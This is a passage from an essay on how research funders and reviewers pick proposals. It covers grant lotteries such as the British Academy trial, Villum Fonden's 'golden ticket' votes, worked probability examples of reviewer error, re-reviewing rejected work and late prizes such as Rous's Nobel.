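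In both groups, 60% of projects led to publications, and the number of patent applications did not differ. DORA, an organisation that promotes better research assessment, likewise reports very similar outputs and careers in *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025). So once the jury had removed the weak proposals, its choice of favourites made no visible difference to these outcomes.

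The trial was too small to prove that there was no difference. The programme funded only 183 projects, including those from before the lottery. If each group had 60 projects, the comparison would miss a true gap of 15 percentage points more than half the time. Publication rate is also a poor measure of importance. A single breakthrough that the jury had passed over could make a lottery worthwhile, and neither account mentions one.

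The British Academy has run a larger trial since 2022 with its small grants in the humanities and social sciences. About 60% of applicants pass the quality check and enter the draw. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70% and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%. This suggests that a lottery attracts people who expected reviewers to turn them down. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it did not yet know what research the grants had produced.

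### Letting one reviewer decide

A lottery gives no weight to a reviewer who sees something the others have missed. A "golden ticket" lets that reviewer select a proposal without the others' agreement. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden uses one in its Villum Experiment programme. According to its *VILLUM Experiment selection process*, three members of a 15-person panel rate each anonymous application independently, and each reviewer can cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund the applications that receive one. It argues in *Villum Experiment 2025* that panels that decide by consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas that at first seem unripe or even naive.

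Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 20% chance of seeing why a proposal is important. A majority will see it about 10% of the time, but at least one reviewer will see it about 49% of the time. Letting any one reviewer approve a proposal alone adds nothing if all three share the same blind spot.

The ticket also helps bad proposals. If each reviewer has a 2% chance of mistaking a weak proposal for a good one, a majority will make that mistake for about one weak proposal in 850, but at least one reviewer will make it for about one in 17. Among 1,000 proposals of which 10 are important, unlimited tickets would rescue about 5 important ones and 58 weak ones. Giving each reviewer only one ticket limits the number of rescues, since 15 reviewers can rescue at most 15 proposals. It also gives reviewers a reason to save the ticket for the proposal they believe in most.

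Golden tickets are spreading faster than evidence about their results. COSSA, an American social science association, reports in *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* that the White House has recommended them and a directorate of the US National Science Foundation is already piloting them. Researchers at Aarhus University are studying the Danish programme. In the university's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, 24 of the programme's grant holders described ordinary funding as conservative and controlling. But they had won with unconventional proposals, and their opinions can't show whether the tickets went to better projects.

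In a proper trial, reviewers would cast decisive votes, but the funder would support only a random half of the proposals that received one. It could then follow both halves, along with proposals that had won funding on their average scores. The NSF plans structured experiments with its review methods, so such a test may be feasible.

### Second looks and late prizes

A rejected proposal or paper might also succeed if someone reviewed it again. The psychologist Tom Stafford took part in a comparison of two selection methods on the same proposals, one of which had applicants review each other. In *Distributed Peer Review*, he reports that the two methods did not fully agree, and concludes that luck plays a large part in what gets funded. A new panel may undo bad luck, but if the first panel lacked knowledge that nobody had yet, a second review has to wait until someone has that knowledge.

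That is a reason to keep rejected work and re-evaluate it years later. Machine learning conferences that publish their rejected submissions already make this possible, but Rasool and colleagues point out that most journals do not release theirs. An archive could stay private until the authors agreed to a new review. AI developers could also store answers that a reward model scored low, and rescore them whenever a better judge became available. Storage would be cheap, but as in the search for rare papers, most of the effort would go into checking false alarms.

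Prizes awarded long afterwards don't require anyone to predict which work will matter. Rous received a Nobel Prize in 1966, 55 years after his paper. But late prizes do little to support the work when it needs support. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a prize 55 years away is worth about 7% of its face value today, even if the winner is certain to live that long. Rous was 87 when he received his, and Heegner died before other mathematicians accepted his proof. Late prizes may be more useful to people who test evaluators, because the committee has already documented why the work mattered.
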